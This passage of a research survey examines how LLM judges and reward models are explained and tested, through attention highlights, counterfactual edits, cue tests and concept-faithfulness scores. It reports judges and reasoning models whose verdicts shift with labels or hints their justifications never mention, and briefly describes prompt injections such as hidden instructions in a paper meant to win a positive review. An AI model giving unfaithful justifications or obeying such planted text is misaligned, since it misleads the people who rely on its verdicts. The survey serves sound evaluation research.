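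Telling the judge to ignore missing words doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the prompt and may change how the judge scores. Deleting whole sentences keeps the grammar intact but still removes content that the summary may need. Rewriting the text avoids most of the damage, but it tests the effect of a particular change as well as where the important words are. The problem should be smaller for judges with narrow criteria. For example, deleting a few words of the explanation should affect the score much less if the judge only checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches a reference.

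None of the studies described here tested whether attention highlights are faithful to a judge's scores. Huang and colleagues used a judge's attention but measured training gains. Chen and colleagues compared averages without intervening. The direct tests of faithfulness come from studies of classification and question answering.

The closest evidence comes from tests in which the cause of the output is known. *AttnTrace* planted malicious passages in long prompts and checked whether attention could find them. On one question-answering dataset, 95% of the passages the method picked out were malicious, and it found 95% of those planted. Wang, Geng and colleagues also used it to find hidden instructions in a research paper meant to make a language model write a positive review. These results are encouraging, but a planted command is a far stronger and more isolated cause than a wrong date.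 They also suggest using an open model as a stand-in when the original model's weights are unavailable. This can help find a suspicious passage, but the stand-in's attention does not explain a hosted judge's score.

Sun and colleagues tested whether highlights can show if a model answered from a passage or from its own memory. They gave five models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, for example that Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, so a good highlight should mark the passage. The five highest attention scores removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about which source a model had used, compared with about 20% for ablation and about 17% for MechLight. When long inputs contained two passages, both attention-based methods favoured the earlier one.

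The poor result surprised Sun and colleagues because attention had scored well on deletion tests. But elsewhere in the paper they interpret their results as supporting a link between deletion scores and usefulness, so it is unclear how well a good deletion score predicts success on cases with a known answer.

The same design would suit a judge. An evaluator could give the judge pairs of summaries that differ only in one date, and keep the pairs for which the judge prefers the correct summary regardless of the order in which the two are shown. The date must be the reason for the preference in these pairs. A highlighting method that can't rank the date above randomly chosen words here is unlikely to be reliable on ordinary pairs, where nobody knows in advance which words determined the preference.

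## Counterfactual explanations of a single verdict

A counterfactual explanation names a change to a text that would have altered the judge's verdict on it. To find one, an evaluator edits the text, runs the judge again and reports which edits changed the verdict. An effect averaged over many texts doesn't explain a single verdict in this way, because a judge that usually marks summaries down for wrong dates may have given a particular summary a 3 for some other reason.

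Most methods so far are for reward models, which are convenient because they score each response separately. The score is a precise number, so even a tiny effect of an edit is visible after one run.

### Edits that flip a preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a reward model preferred one response to another. They edit one of the two responses, leave the other unchanged, and check whether the model's preference flips. The edited response is a counterfactual if it does and a semifactual if it doesn't.

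In one illustration, a user asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the preferred response is "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend." Replacing "bonding types" with "some things" lowers the reward, but not below that of the rejected response, so this edit is a semifactual. Replacing "practise with" with "copy from" reverses the preference. Together, the edits show that the response is still preferred when its advice is vaguer, but not when it recommends cheating.

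Each edit targets one of 15 fixed attributes: avoiding an answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response, then rewrites the response around those words, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. This gives 30 edited responses per comparison.

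Jiang and colleagues want the edits to be grammatical and meaningful, stay close to the original, differ from one another, and push against the original preference. These aims conflict to some extent. On a harmlessness dataset, the method flipped the preference both by worsening the preferred response and by improving the rejected one in 68% of comparisons. When the editor could change only the words it had picked out, the edits stayed closer to the original, but the figure fell to 49%.

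They tested the method on three reward models and three datasets, with random rewrites by GPT-4o as one baseline. The table gives the share of comparisons in which at least one of 15 edits flipped the preference.

| Dataset | Preferred response made to lose: attribute edits | Preferred response made to lose: random edits | Rejected response made to win: attribute edits | Rejected response made to win: random edits |
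|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 76% | 64% | 85% | 38% |
| Helpfulness | 81% | 84% | 98% | 23% |
| HelpSteer2 (long responses) | 83% | 86% | 39% | 5% |

Random edits made the preferred response lose about as often as attribute edits did, though this may be partly because they changed the meaning more. Even so, a flip after an attribute edit is only weak evidence that the attribute named in the instruction caused it.

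Attribute edits were far better than random edits at making the rejected response win, but the comparison is flawed because the instruction for an attribute edit also told GPT-4o to make the response better than its rival, while the instruction for a random edit gave no direction. A fairer baseline would have been an instruction to improve the response without naming an attribute.

Which attributes matter most also depends on the direction of the edit. Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by how often they made a preferred response lose, and again by how often they made a rejected response win. The correlation between the two rankings never exceeded 0.49 in absolute value and was often close to zero. An explanation that cites harmlessness should therefore specify which response the editor changed.

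These edits can suggest useful hypotheses. In one comparison about betting on dog fights, inserting "the hell" into the preferred response raised its reward. Jiang and colleagues then collected 110 comparisons in which the editor made the same kind of insertion. Five reward models preferred the ruder version in 15% to 75% of them, which is much stronger evidence of a defect than the original example.

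### RewardExplainer: adding and removing a behaviour

A fixed list can't contain a reason that nobody thought of in advance. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model to write its own candidate reasons, which they call mechanisms. An example is "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process." The training works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs of scored responses, and a smaller open model learns to imitate it. This model is the explainer.
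2. The explainer proposes mechanisms for another 4,000 pairs, sampling four times per pair, and near-duplicates are dropped.
3. Another model looks for short phrases in each response that show the behaviour. A mechanism goes forward only if the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scored response and absent or much weaker in the lower-scored one.
4. GPT-5.4-mini adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, with instructions to leave everything else alone, including mistakes.
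5. The reward model scores both edited responses. The mechanism passes if the addition raised the reward and the removal lowered it.
6. Direct preference optimization trains the explainer to favour mechanisms that passed over ones that did not.

After training, the explainer can produce a reason in one step, without any edits. This saves a lot of computation, but each new reason is an untested prediction about the reward model.

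He and colleagues evaluated the explainers on 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms per pair and GPT-5-mini as the editor. The table shows how many mechanisms passed both tests. The ranges cover three explainers of different sizes.

| Reward model | Attributes from the contrastive method | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation only | Explainer after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21% | 36% | 32–33% | 44–48% |
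| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 25–28% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 36–40% | 43–45% |

Training on the reward model's feedback helped, but more than half of even the best explainer's mechanisms failed at least one test. Anyone who relies on a single mechanism should therefore run the two edits for that case.

For the contrastive baseline, GPT-4o chose three attributes from the fixed list for each pair, and each one counted as an explanation. The original method identifies which of 15 edits flip the preference and allows for attributes that don't matter, so the 19–23% in the contrastive column is not the original method's error rate.

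### What would chance give?

If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, and the two outcomes were independent, 25% of mechanisms would pass by chance. The contrastive attributes pass less often than that, and the fully trained explainers exceed it by 13 to 23 percentage points.

However, the 25% assumes that every mechanism reached the editing stage. For RM-Mistral-7B, the contrastive attributes' pass rates for addition, removal and both correspond exactly to 224, 231 and 173 out of 900, the total number of mechanisms across all pairs. So attributes that failed the check in step 3 probably counted as failures, though the paper doesn't state this. If only half of the mechanisms reached the editor, coin tosses would give a pass rate of 12.5% of the total.

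We can avoid this problem by taking only the mechanisms that passed the addition test and measuring what share also passed the removal test. Coin tosses would give 50%. The shares for RM-Mistral-7B were all well above that, at 77% for the contrastive attributes, 78% for GPT-4o and 74–80% for the trained explainers, but training made almost no difference. Training helped by getting more mechanisms past the addition test, perhaps because the trained explainers were better at describing real differences between the responses.

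It is also unclear whether 50% is the right baseline for removal. Careless editing is more likely to harm a high-scoring response than improve it, so removing almost anything might lower its reward most of the time. A placebo edit, which changes about as much text in the same place but leaves the behaviour intact, would test this. The figures above would mean very little if placebo removals lowered the reward in 75% of cases.

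The paper has no such test. He and colleagues made random edits to 50 pairs, but only to compare the quality of rewriting methods, and they don't report how those edits affected the reward. Scoring them would have been a useful start, although random edits are cruder than a proper placebo.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs edits that should change a verdict with edits that affect only style. The stylistic edits are needed because a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would otherwise appear perfectly sensitive to whatever property the edits were meant to change. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim's meaning.

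The tests in *RewardExplainer* are also very easy to pass, because any change in the right direction counts. In one example, two answers to "Why are waves always on land?" have rewards that differ by 8.78. Removing the better answer's request to specify the type of wave lowers its reward by 0.31, less than 4% of the gap, and this counts as a success. The paper presents 12 other mechanisms that passed both tests, for four pairs of responses. Only four of their 24 edits changed the reward enough to flip the preference, and all four were removals.

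Some outside evidence suggests that the mechanisms describe real tendencies of the reward models. He and colleagues took mechanisms that seemed unrelated to quality, such as padding, and used them to build extra training data that discourages rewarding those behaviours. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a benchmark of responses that exploit reward models rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. For the Skywork model, the advantage over ordinary data was only 0.4 points. These results suggest that some mechanisms are useful in general, but they don't show that the explanation of any one preference is right.

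### Why a successful edit may not be the reason

An evaluator can confirm that an edit flips the model's preference by running the model on the edited text, but the further claim that what the edit changed was the reason for the original preference can still be wrong in several ways.

Different edits can flip the same preference. In another example from *RewardExplainer*, a reward model scores a structured answer about mixing red and blue paint 1.14 higher than a chatty one. Making the structured answer's wording less concise lowers its reward by 1.20, making its format less organised lowers it by 1.86, and adding conversational padding lowers it by 3.28. Each edit is enough to flip the preference, so none of them can be the only reason for it. Two of the edits also overlap, since concise wording and lack of padding are nearly the same thing.

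The effects can't be treated as shares of the gap either. In another pair, the question is how many legs a MacBook has. The better answer is none, the worse answer is four, and their rewards differ by 6.73. Adding each of three mechanisms to the worse answer raises its reward by 1.46, 5.56 and 5.73. These effects total about 12.8, almost twice the gap, so they must overlap. None of the three mechanisms is about the worse answer being false, which is the first reason most readers would give.

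The opposite problem occurs when a text has two flaws and either one is enough to keep the score down. Suppose a summary has a wrong date and a wrong name, and the judge gives at most 3 to any summary with a factual error. Correcting either error alone leaves the score at 3. Testing one edit at a time would therefore suggest that neither error mattered, although correcting both would raise the score.

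The smallest successful edit is not necessarily the most informative. Definitions of counterfactual explanations usually ask for a minimal change, but which change is minimal depends on the distance measure. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries (2025)* uses data about houses, where an evaluator can divide a change in the number of bedrooms by the possible range. Text has no such natural scale. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs (2026)* uses edit distance and similarity of meaning, and does not claim that its edits are the smallest possible.

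In the summary example, replacing "approved" with "passed" might change the most likely rating from 3 to 4, because the two ratings were almost equally probable. That edit would show that the verdict was close. Correcting the date explains the low score much better, because it moves the expected rating much further.

### Edits written by models

All these methods rely on a language model to change one thing and leave the rest alone. The examples in *RewardExplainer* show that this is difficult even when the instructions forbid improvements. In one, the editor is told to add the source of the information to the answer "FM system". It writes "According to the statement, FM systems", which also corrects the singular to the plural. The reward rises by 1.20, and it is impossible to tell how much of that comes from the correction. In another, the editor is told to make a confused answer about flying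 cattle more direct. It adds a sentence saying that cattle cannot fly, which also makes the answer more accurate.

An evaluator could instead have the editor write two new versions of the response, one with the behaviour and one without it, and compare their scores with each other rather than with the original's. Habits of the editor that affect both versions equally would then mostly cancel out, but a correction that appears in only one version would still distort the result.

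He and colleagues use model-written edits for both training and testing, so the same weakness can affect both. An explainer could learn to propose mechanisms that prompt an editor to improve the response in other ways. Those mechanisms would also do well in the test, especially since both editors come from the same company. Having people write the edits for a sample of mechanisms would show how serious the problem is.

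Someone also has to confirm that an edit changed what it was supposed to change, and the answer depends heavily on who checks. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite texts to change their correct label, for example from sports news to business news. Fifteen models and 90 people then judged the results. Checking whether an edit made a response less clear or removed an error is the same kind of problem, whereas checking whether a judge's verdict flipped only requires running the judge again.

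For one set of 45 rewritten news items, the share of labels that had changed was 27% according to a BERT model trained on the same dataset, 71% according to Phi-4, a general language model, and 84% according to people. For film reviews rewritten by the same editor model, the share was at least 87% according to every individual model tested, but only 58% according to people. Models unrelated to the editor and not trained on the dataset came closest to people overall, but even the best differed from them by about 23 percentage points on average.

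Human judgments are an imperfect standard here, because people agreed only moderately and some of the rewritten texts had no clear label. One described a baseball pitcher who "struck out 14 deals" in a game at the "National Exchange". Still, the results are a good reason to avoid using the same model to write the edits and check them. In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-5-mini wrote the edits that were rated and was also one of the two raters, giving average scores above 9 out of 10. The other rater, GPT-4.1-mini, gave similar scores, but it comes from the same company.

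Chen and colleagues were more careful about this in their study of scientific claims. Human annotators decided whether each edit should change the verdict, and the study used models from one family to write the edits, another to check them and a third to judge the results.

### Applying these methods to judges that write text

Both methods need only a model's inputs and scores, so an evaluator can use them with a hosted judge. The main difficulty is noise. In the summary example, if the judge rates the same text twice at temperature 1, the second rating will be higher 31% of the time. An edit with no effect would therefore pass the addition test 31% of the time, and would pass both tests about 10% of the time if the other response's ratings were similarly spread.

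Averaging many ratings doesn't solve this if any change in the right direction still counts. Exact ties become rarer, so an edit with no effect passes each test closer to 50% of the time and both tests closer to 25%. The evaluator has to require a change larger than the sampling error, or compare the edit with placebo edits rated in the same way.

A pairwise judge reads both responses together, so an edit to one can change how it interprets the other. This can't happen with a reward model that scores each response separately. The evaluator should run every edited pair in both orders. If the judge writes reasons before its verdict, the edit can change those reasons too, and the result includes any effect this has on the verdict.

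Pass-or-fail verdicts also don't show small effects, and a verdict that stays the same is hard to interpret. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had one model write pairs of medical responses, one meant to satisfy a grading criterion and the other to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, acting as the judge, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The judge may have ignored important differences, but some responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. Anyone explaining a single verdict therefore has to read the edited text before concluding that the property didn't matter. A finer rating scale would also help, because it could reveal smaller changes.

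Some explanations of judges that write text look counterfactual but don't test whether editing the input would change the verdict. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, explain judges that decide whether a prompt is harmful. One judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The explanation was that the prompt seemed harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite its "culinary context".

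To produce this, one language model suggests concepts, and LIME estimates which words influenced the verdict by perturbing the input. Another language model then keeps the concepts that those words support. Gajcin and colleagues describe the concepts as sufficient to flip the outcome, but the procedure does not test this by changing a whole concept and rerunning the judge. An evaluator could easily do so here by asking about filleting the fish instead, or by making the cooking context more explicit, and checking whether the judge still calls the question harmful.

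## Does the justification mention what moved the verdict?

If changing one detail of the prompt reverses a judge's verdict, a written justification that never mentions that detail has left out something that mattered. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. The model preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs. With only the genders swapped, it still preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

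This test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added features to prompts that pushed models towards particular answers, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, and found that the models often gave those answers without mentioning the features. Later studies applied the test to judges, using labels that give a text's author or date.

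### The cue test

A cue is information shown to the judge that should not affect the score. For a pairwise judge, the test works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of responses and choose two labels, such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)".
2. Attach one label to the first response and the other to the second, and run the judge.
3. Swap the labels, keep the texts and their order the same, and run the judge again.
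4. Count the pairs whose verdict changed. Their share is the verdict shift rate.
5. Count the justifications that name the label as a reason. Their share is the cue acknowledgement rate.

The order of the texts never changes, so any preference for the first position is present in both runs. A judge that ignores the labels will have a shift rate near zero and no label effect to acknowledge. A high shift rate with a low acknowledgement rate is the worrying result.

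In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The labels gave either a date or a source (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source). The table shows how often each judge chose the first text when the favoured label was on the first text and when it was on the second, with the difference in brackets.

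| Favoured label and its rival | Texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1950 | ELI5 | 72%, 42% (30) | 58%, 42% (16) |
| 2025, 1950 | LitBench | 77%, 61% (16) | 77%, 73% (4) |
| Expert, unknown | ELI5 | 62%, 44% (18) | not tested |
| Human, unknown | LitBench | 78%, 64% (14) | 85%, 79% (6) |
| Human, language model | LitBench | 78%, 62% (16) | 83%, 61% (22) |

The cue acknowledgement rate was zero for both judges under every label. The justifications instead cited qualities of the winning text, such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

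The paper calls the differences in brackets verdict shift rates, but they differ slightly from what step 4 counts because they are net figures. A pair that moves towards the newer label cancels one that moves towards the older label. GPT-4o's difference of 30 on ELI5 means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, but the same two percentages could also result from as many as 86 changes, 58 in one direction and 28 in the other. The net figure is therefore a good measure of whether a label helps on average, but a poor measure of how many verdicts depend on it.

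Small differences may also be due to chance. Gemini's difference of 4 on LitBench could come from four changed verdicts, and if each were equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. GPT-4o's difference of 30 is far too large to be chance. Rerunning identical prompts would show how many verdicts change without any swap.

### Labels that judges mention but hardly use

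A judge can also make the opposite error and mention a label that made no difference. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges, all now old models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. It used the same number of pairs as before and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's differences for the date labels exactly match those in the earlier study, so they should probably not count as a second confirmation.

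For most combinations of judge and label, the acknowledgement rate was again at or near zero, even when the effect was very large. Claude 3 Haiku had a net shift of 71 points towards stories labelled 2025, but none of its justifications mentioned the date. The paper's title is too strong, though, because on ELI5 76% of Qwen3's justifications and 58% of Gemma's mentioned the author's education.

The same two judges also mentioned ethnicity in 46% and 25% of their justifications on ELI5, although their net shifts were only −3 and 0 points. The results include all four combinations of whether the verdict shifted and whether the justification mentioned the label. Each cell below gives the net shift in points and the share of justifications that mentioned the label.

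| | Label often mentioned | Label never mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts moved | Qwen3, date, ELI5: 32 points, 57% | Claude 3 Haiku, date, LitBench: 71 points, 0% |
| Verdicts barely moved | Qwen3, ethnicity, ELI5: −3 points, 46% | GPT-4o, gender, ELI5: 2 points, 0% |

The Haiku result is an omission. The ethnicity result looks like a false reason, because a reader would think ethnicity had affected the verdicts when it apparently had not. We can't treat a high acknowledgement rate as a sign of honesty without checking whether the label had any effect.

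There are two reasons to be cautious about the ethnicity result. The net shift could hide changes in both directions, for instance if the judge favoured the label "Black" for some questions and "White" for others. A judge might also write that "the response by the Black author is clearer" just to identify the response, without claiming that the label affected the verdict. *The Silent Judge* defined acknowledgement as naming the label as a reason, whereas *The Judge Who Never Admits* used a looser standard and counted explicit references to it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) separates noticing a cue from using it, and found that some judges, including GPT-5.5, mentioned citations even when they declared a tie.

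How often judges mention labels also depends on the task, so a judge that passes the test on factual answers (ELI5) can fail it on stories (LitBench). Averaged over all judges and labels, the net shift was about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while the acknowledgement rate was 10% on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench. Gemma mentioned dates in 46% of its ELI5 justifications but in none of its LitBench ones, even though its LitBench verdicts still shifted by 31 points.

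### What a rate says about one justification

Suppose GPT-4o prefers an ELI5 answer labelled 2025 and its justification praises the answer's clarity. The 30-point shift doesn't show whether the label decided this particular verdict, but the published percentages allow a rough check of how often it decided such verdicts. Over the two runs, GPT-4o chose the answer labelled 2025 in 72 + 58 = 130 of 200 verdicts. For at least 30 pairs, it chose the answer labelled 2025 both times, which accounts for 60 of the 130 verdicts. So the label decided at least 46% of these verdicts, and possibly many more.

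The acknowledgement rate is even harder to apply to a single case because it covers every justification, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its ELI5 justifications, and its net shift was 32 points. If exactly 32 verdicts changed, the justifications that mention the date could cover all of those pairs or none of them. It would be more useful to compare the mention rate for pairs whose verdict changed with the rate for pairs whose verdict stayed the same. If the two rates are equal, the reader can't infer from a mention whether the label mattered.

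Someone who has to defend or challenge one verdict can run the test on that pair. In an invented example, a judge chooses the first summary in 18 of 20 runs when that summary has the expert label, and in 9 of 20 when the other summary has it. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13, so the label very probably affects this verdict. If the original justification doesn't mention the label, it leaves out an important influence on this verdict, whatever the judge does on other pairs.

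### Unmentioned hints in reasoning models

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to such questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their main result was that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

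Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted acknowledgements only when the model had switched to that answer, which excludes cases where the hint had no effect. Among 10,276 switches, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

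How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its kind. They acknowledged an answer key obtained through unauthorised access in 79.4% of cases, an expert's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim about their own earlier answer in 35.5%. An authorship label is much more like an expert's opinion than a stolen answer key, so judges may often fail to mention its influence.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers detect an acknowledgement. Young's main method asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. The main method gave an overall rate of 69.7% and the second gave 82.6%. For hints that cited an expert's opinion, the gap was wider, at 53.9% and 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% by the main method, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, which Young attributes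 partly to using more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky unless they used the same hints and definition.

Models may acknowledge a hint in their reasoning text but not in their final answer. A keyword search found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, although final answers may omit it because they are short. A justification returned with a verdict is part of the final answer, so if a vendor hides the reasoning text, the user may never learn that the model discussed a label there.

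Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied how a hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. They took 40 questions for which a professor's supposed opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, pasted the part before the cut into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish it 100 times.

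The model reached the wrong answer more often as the pasted part got longer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence was responsible for it. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

They found something similar when Qwen3-8B screened job applicants. Changing only the name on a résumé, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity, changed which points the model raised about the candidate. A label could likewise determine which strengths and weaknesses a judge mentions, even if every reason in its justification is true and influenced the verdict. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the reasons the judge gives for the same text under the two labels.

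### When the prompt doesn't ask about the label

One objection to the cue studies is that nobody asked the judges about the labels. The published prompt instructed the judge to consider "correctness and clarity" and to give "a brief explanation of why this response is better". A judge that praised clarity was following its instructions, and "because it is from 2025" would have been an odd reply. Omitting the label's influence shows that the justification is incomplete, but the reasons it gives could still be accurate.

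Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, develop this argument for written reasoning in general. No short text can list everything that affected a model's answer, so they argue that a missing hint may reflect compression. If so, a model that writes many explanations should eventually mention the hint in one of them. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint:

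faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of samples that gave the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the value for Gemma 3 4B approached 0.9 at k = 16, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. More samples made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was an answer hidden in the question's metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the correct choice.

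The result for Gemma shows that the model can mention the professor, but it gives little assurance to a person reading only one explanation. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. A value near 0.9 is therefore compatible with about seven out of eight explanations omitting the hint.

False detections would also add up over many samples. In a manual check, only 36% of the mentions that Zaman and Srivastava's detection model reported were correct. If the model wrongly reported a mention in 5% of explanations, the chance of at least one false report in 16 explanations would be 56%. The flat results for the other two hints suggest that false detections aren't the whole cause, unless the model makes more mistakes with the professor hint.

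Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission alone doesn't make the rest of a justification false, but a judge's omission can mislead readers as much as a false statement would. Someone who reads that a summary won because it was clearer will reasonably expect it to win again with a different label. The fairest version of the cue test would ask the judge to list everything in the prompt that affected its verdict, including information about the author. It should also ask this about pairs where the label had no effect, because a direct question may lead the judge to mention the label every time.

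### When the label is legitimate evidence

A second objection is that some labels should affect a verdict. When a judge can't check a scientific explanation, it is reasonable for it to favor an expert over an unknown source, and to mark down an answer from 1950 because it may be out of date. Marioriyad and colleagues made up their labels, but the judges had no way to detect that. The objection is weaker for LitBench, since a story isn't worse because someone wrote it in 1950, and it doesn't apply to labels such as ethnicity.

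*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict from three ordinary runs, then added a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion, and ran the judge three more times. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. It affected all four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

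The note's claim about the result mattered much more than the mention of an expert. In a related test on Sonnet 4.6, a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as an irrelevant note of the same length. Claims from an expert moved the judge more than claims from another language model did, as they should if the judge treats the note as evidence.

Since the note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. Sonnet 4.6 followed 30% of the true notes and 18% of the false ones. That difference suggests some ability to tell true notes from false ones, although the cases the judge originally got wrong were probably also closer calls. Telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the false changes from 18% to 5%, but also the corrections from 30% to 12%.

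To test whether a judge treats a label as evidence, one can make the label less credible and see whether its effect shrinks. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) ran a similar test on judges that could consult a record when checking whether documents were up to date. Gaps in the record caused them to miss faults. After a warning that the record was incomplete, or a note that made it less authoritative, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these faults again. Claude recovered seven of the eight it had lost, too few to be statistically significant, and Gemma improved least. But false alarms also returned to about the level seen without any record, so the judges seem to have stopped using the record rather than weighing it more carefully.

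Even if the objection is right and the label should have moved the verdict, the justification should still mention the label. If a judge prefers an answer because it is labelled as an expert's, the reader needs to know that to check whether the author really was an expert.

### Comparing several reasons at once

The cue test covers one label at a time, but a justification usually gives several reasons. Matton and colleagues measure causal concept faithfulness, which is whether the concepts a model mentions most often are also the ones that affect its answer most. A concept is a piece of information in the prompt, such as a candidate's age.

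The method first measures each concept's effect by changing the concept, comparing the model's new distribution of answers with the original one, and averaging over the possible changes. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P′(y) ln(P′(y) / P(y)), where P is the original distribution, P′ is the new one and the sum is over the possible answers y. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the example of the news summary with a wrong date, correcting the date gives a divergence of 0.26. The divergence doesn't show whether a judge's rating rose or fell, so the change in the expected rating, which was 0.51 in this example, is often more useful.

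The second quantity is how often the explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer, averaged over the original and edited versions of the question. The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between the two quantities across all concepts in the question.

Suppose the prompt also labels the news summary as written by an expert, and removing this label changes the expected rating by 0.30. The judge writes many justifications, with the following invented results.

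| Concept | Change in expected rating | Share of justifications that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Neutral sentence | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Expert label | 0.30 | 0 |

The mean effect is 0.283 and the mean mention rate is 0.533. Multiplying each concept's two deviations from these means and adding the products gives 0.034. The squared deviations add up to 0.111 for the effects and 0.447 for the mention rates, so the correlation is

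0.034 / √(0.111 × 0.447) = 0.15.

The correlation is low because the justifications omit the label and credit the neutral sentence, which hardly affects the verdict. If the judge stopped mentioning the neutral sentence but still never mentioned the label, the correlation would rise to 0.83. That looks good, even though the justifications would still omit an influence more than half as large as the wrong date's. The table is therefore more informative than the correlation.

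With so few concepts, the correlation is also very unstable. Matton and colleagues deal with this by pooling information across questions:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in each question, suggests alternative values and assigns each concept to a broader category.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times.
4. A hierarchical Bayesian regression estimates the effects, on the assumption that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size.
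5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as influential.
6. The effects and mention rates are put on a common scale within each question, and a second hierarchical regression estimates the correlation for each question and for the whole dataset.

Three models answered 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. None of the models was acting as a judge, so the scores below don't measure how faithful judges' justifications are. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

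| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5 has the highest score on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which is generally incompetent. For GPT-4o, the two men's wealth had an effect of 0.64, but the explanations never mentioned it. The men's tasks had an effect of only 0.03, and every explanation mentioned them. GPT-4o's score for this question was −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although wealth had an effect of 0.28 and its explanations mentioned wealth only 2% of the time. As in the invented example, the score was high despite a serious omission.

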